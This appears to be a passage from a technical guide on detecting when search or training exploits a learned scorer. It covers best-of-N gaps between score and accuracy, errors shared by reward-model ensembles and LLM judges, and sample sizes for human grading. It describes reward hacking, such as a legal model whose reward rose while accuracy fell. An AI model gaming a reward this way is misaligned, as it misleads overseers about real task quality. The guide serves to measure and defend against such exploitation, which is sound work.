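A search chooses among candidates that may be much more alike than the examples in a test set. Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this effect with simulated robots in *Goodhart in the Planner*. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, samples 256 noisy variations on its next actions, and weights them by a scorer trained on pairwise preferences. One scorer, trained on 500 synthetic labels for opening a drawer, ranked 88 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. Hard search with this scorer opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs, while the imitating policy alone opened it every time.

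A scorer trained on 300 human comparisons had the highest held-out accuracy, 97 per cent, but hard search with it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The labeller could not decide 55 of the 300 pairs, and further tests by Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner needed the order of those close pairs. Conversely, a scorer for a hopping robot correlated at only 0.08 with the true reward on its labelled data but at 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

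The test they propose is to take 100 pairs of the planner's candidates, rank each pair by true quality and count how often the scorer agrees. If the share of agreement is c and both quantities are normally distributed, the correlation is

ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).

Agreement on 75 of 100 pairs gives a correlation of 0.71, and agreement on 52 gives 0.06. With 100 pairs, the standard error of c, the fraction of pairs in agreement, is about 0.05. That is small enough to distinguish a good scorer from a useless one, but not a weak scorer from a useless one. If answers are simply right or wrong, a team can pair a right answer with a wrong answer to the same problem, and c is then the AUROC within a problem.

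The team should repeat the test on candidates from late in a search. Bakshi and Bose found that the scorer ranked candidates less accurately in situations that hard search reached than in those the imitating policy reached, in all but one of the settings where search exploited the scorer.

### Score and accuracy at each budget

Once the search is running, the most direct test is to plot the selected outputs' average probe score and checked accuracy against the search budget. As an example with invented figures, suppose a probe is calibrated on ordinary answers and a team grades 200 selected outputs at each budget.

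| Answers sampled per question | Average score of winners | Share of winners that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

With 64 samples, the winners score 0.95 on average but only 78 per cent are right. The standard error of that share is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200), or 0.029, so the gap of 0.17 is almost six standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

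The winner's curse can't explain the gap either if the probe is well calibrated on every question. If, for each question, 95 per cent of the answers that score 0.95 are right, then the answers best-of-N picks at 0.95 are right just as often, because it selects only by score, and there is no gap. A gap therefore shows that the calibration fails for the selected answers. For example, high scores may be less reliable on hard questions. Even a hard question will often have a high-scoring answer among 64 samples, but a single sample seldom produces one. The row for one sample is needed as a control, because a gap there would mean that the probe is miscalibrated on the new questions even without selection.

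With 16 samples, the gap is already nearly three standard errors, so the scores are overstated, but selection is still useful because accuracy is higher than at any other budget. The later fall in accuracy is harder to establish. From 16 to 64 samples, accuracy falls by 4 points with a standard error of 4, and the fall becomes clear only at 256 samples. Grading winners for the same questions at every budget makes the comparison more precise, because questions for which two budgets pick the same answer add no noise to the difference.

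Real curves can have either shape. *SARL* (2026) sampled 256 answers to each of 30 competition problems and selected among them using a reward for the structure of the reasoning. Both the reward and the checked accuracy rose substantially up to 256 samples, apart from a small fluctuation. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compared a small proxy test with a full benchmark on candidate solutions to a genomics task, finding short patterns in DNA. The two scores agreed for most candidates but diverged above a proxy score of about 0.87. In one pool of 114 candidates, the one with the highest proxy score was badly flawed, so the selected candidate's benchmark score fell as the number of candidates grew. It did not fall in a second pool, which had no such candidate.

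*The Little Scientist* drew these curves from a fixed pool of outputs by repeatedly picking N at random and recording the winner's benchmark score. This gives a whole curve without generating anything new, but the curve depends on very few outputs at large N. In a pool of 114, the winner at large N is nearly always the same output.

If a search replans at each step, a team that watches only for a rising average score can miss exploitation. When hard search failed on Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, the scorer's estimate of what the robot had actually done rose sharply with synthetic labels, but with human labels it fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret the fall as the planner choosing plans that look good at the time but do not hold up at the next step.

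### How many answers to grade

With an exact checker, a team can grade everything. When people do the grading, the number depends on the size of the gap it wants to detect. If a share p of the winners is right and the gap is g, the gap equals z standard errors when the team grades

n = p(1 − p) × (z / g)²

answers. With z = 2, a real gap of this size would pass the usual threshold for significance only about half the time, because chance can make the observed gap smaller. Detecting it four times out of five takes z = 2.8.

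| Average score | Share right | Gap | Answers for z = 2 | Answers for z = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 24 | 47 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 51 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 144 | 283 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 300 | 588 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 651 | 1,276 |

Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 280 graded answers when most winners are right, and about twice as many when a quarter of them are wrong. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

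The formula assumes independent answers. In a search like that of Yang and colleagues, many finished traces share a prefix and any mistakes in it. If a team grades 10 traces from each of 20 searches, and the correlation between grades from the same search is 0.5, the 200 grades are equivalent to 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36 independent ones. The gap of 0.17 would then be only 2.5 standard errors from zero. Grading one winner from each of 200 searches avoids the problem.

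Graded answers also lose their value if the team keeps using them to make decisions. Suppose it tries 20 equally good search settings on the same 200 questions. With a standard error of 3 points and independent errors, the best-looking setting will seem more than 5 points better than it is. In practice the errors are partly shared, so the real figure would be lower. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even an overall result can leak information if it repeatedly influences selection or the decision to stop, and recommends keeping an unused final set.

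### Second opinions

Grading is slow, so a team may also want a second scorer to rate every output the search selects. This could be a probe on another layer, one trained on other data, or one on a different model that processes the same text. The search must never use the second scorer to select outputs. If the first scorer's ratings of the selected outputs rise with the search budget and the second scorer's ratings fall behind, the search is probably exploiting the first scorer's errors.

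Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this for text-based reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each copy saw. Then they fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. The 25 resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary data. The table shows average ratings of the summary that one of these reward models picked from N candidates, for models with 3 billion parameters.

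| N | Rating by the model that chose | By models from the same pretraining | By models from other pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At N = 64, reward models from other pretraining runs measured about 76 per cent of the improvement measured by the model that did the choosing. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the choosing model measured about 89 per cent, probably because they shared more of its errors. Two probes on different layers of one language model also share their pretraining, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than agreement between probes on two separate models.

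Training the probes on different data may also help. Jao and Lampinen's two probes with an AUROC of 0.94 had apparently learned different shortcuts, so disagreement between them might have exposed those shortcuts. But growing disagreement, like the gap between score and accuracy, does not prove that the search is doing harm. All three columns in the table were still rising at N = 64.

### Errors that all scorers share

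Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between scorers. Suppose the score from scorer i is

s_i = V + C + E_i,

where V is the output's quality, C is an error common to all the scorers and E_i is that scorer's own error. The difference between two scores is E_i − E_j, from which C has dropped out. Averaging more scorers shrinks the E terms and leaves C as it was. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point: if all the evaluators respond to one spurious feature, the average moves without any disagreement among them.

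In the first study of such ensembles for language models, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They measured true quality with a much larger reward model. They found no over-optimisation when choosing among up to 12,500 answers if they used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. A plain average of the five scores did lead to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were flipped.

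Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about ensembles. In their experiments, ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but all the members still shared some errors. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the members gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

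The difference between the two studies may come from the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which gives the reward models no consistent mistake to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences on two of their three tasks. They add that ensembles tend to express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but are overconfident far from the training data, where optimisation may push the outputs.

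In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, disagreement among five scorers understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. If the errors the scorers share are independent of their individual errors, disagreement captured only about 13 per cent of the error variance in that worst case. A penalty for disagreement rescued hard search on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where it succeeded in all 10 runs, but with human labels it succeeded in only one.

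Language models used as judges have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open models were worth only 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Kohli argues that no way of weighting the votes can make up for this, because the votes don't contain the missing information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which an average of 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

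### Unusual activations and changes in style

If probes fail far from their training data, a team can measure how far away the winners are. One way is to reduce each activation to, say, 50 principal components, rescale each component to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary outputs, and add up the squares:

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₅₀².

For normally distributed activations, D² averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so a winner with D² = 90 is very unusual. The test detects broad changes better than narrow ones. If an exploit moves one component by 4 standard deviations, D² rises by only about 16, which is easy to miss. The team should therefore also look at individual components and check that the 50 it kept include the direction the probe reads.

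An activation can be unusual without the probe being exploited. In Bakshi and Bose's window-opening task, most situations lay outside the labelled data even without search, and search with the learned scorer still improved the result. Selection also makes winning outputs unusual by design. It is more useful to compare right and wrong winners with similar scores. If the wrong ones are much further from ordinary outputs, distance can help decide which winners to check.

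Changes in length or style are easier to interpret. The team compares the winning outputs with randomly chosen outputs for the same questions, counting words, lists, repeated sentences, stock phrases and hedges. Eisenstein and colleagues compared their models' outputs with the preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Lists were about equally common in both sets of answers, so checking which features the labellers favoured would not have predicted the later sharp increase in lists.

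Correct answers may be longer, so the team then has to check whether accuracy depends on the feature among winners with the same score. If long winners scoring 0.95 are correct less often than short ones with that score, the probe overweights length. Adding the feature to answers known to be wrong tests this more directly.

A style measure can stop helping to tell good answers from bad ones during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal tasks with a reward based only on surface features, and used a separate measure to track whether such features were coming to dominate its answers. In the first 45 of 476 training steps, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell. Before training, the answers scored from 0.44 to 0.99 on the separate measure and included both right and wrong ones. After training, nearly all scored close to 0.99 and almost all were wrong.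 A team could still detect the collapse by comparing the distribution of scores before and after training.

Counting also detects only the problems someone thought to count, so the team should read some of the outputs the search selected. Bakshi and Bose's recordings show a robot arm parked in a corner that the scorer rated highly, and another pulling at the air about 10 centimetres short of the drawer's handle.

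### When no exact check exists

For audits, open-ended advice or long proofs, no program can supply the accuracy curve. Using a second automatic scorer instead can be misleading, because it may share the first probe's errors. In the invented example, 44 of the 200 winners are wrong. Suppose 40 of those contain something both scorers score highly, such as confident stock phrases, and the second scorer rejects only the other four. It then approves 196 of the 200, or 98 per cent, which seems to confirm the first probe's average of 0.95, although true accuracy is 78 per cent.

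The problem is worse if both scorers learned from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained models with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen them. PaLM 2's scores showed more cases where stronger optimisation made the output worse. Testing on new questions doesn't help because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, the same judge is biased on those too.

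People can grade a random sample of winners, using the sample sizes above. If they find no failures among n winners, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n, which is 3 per cent for 100 winners and 1 per cent for 300. The graders should see the winners mixed with randomly chosen outputs and without the scores, because their expectations may otherwise bias their grades.

Such a sample measures how often graders approve of the winners, which can differ from how often the winners are right. Suppose graders accept 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If they approve 78 per cent of the winners, then 80 per cent are right. But the search may have selected wrong answers because they are convincing. If graders accept half of those, the same 78 per cent approval means that only 62 per cent are right. Grading more answers in the same way would not show which of these is true.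 To find out, a team can have experts check a small part of the sample much more thoroughly, by looking up the facts or redoing the work, and measure how many of the wrong answers the ordinary graders accepted.

The graders should not be the people who labelled the probe's training data. Bakshi and Bose ran their 100-pair test with human rankings instead of the true ones, and let the result determine how hard the planner searched. When the person who had labelled the scorer's training data also ranked the test pairs, the scorer looked trustworthy, so the planner searched harder, and the robot opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner hardly searched and the robot succeeded in all 10. Both people had called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, which also made the scorer look better, because the pairs they decided were easier. Correcting for the ties raised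 the robot's success with the first person's rankings to 10 out of 10.

Human grading could also test whether a Value Probe finds real misbehaviour or a judge's mistakes. Jao and Lampinen ran 180 audits per method on each of their main targets. On Gemma 3 12B, the average peak score was 0.80 with the Max Value Probe and 0.72 with random selection. If people graded each winning reply yes or no, and the shares of yes grades matched these scores, the 0.08 difference would be only 1.8 standard errors. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 440 audits per method, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares the methods behaviour by behaviour.
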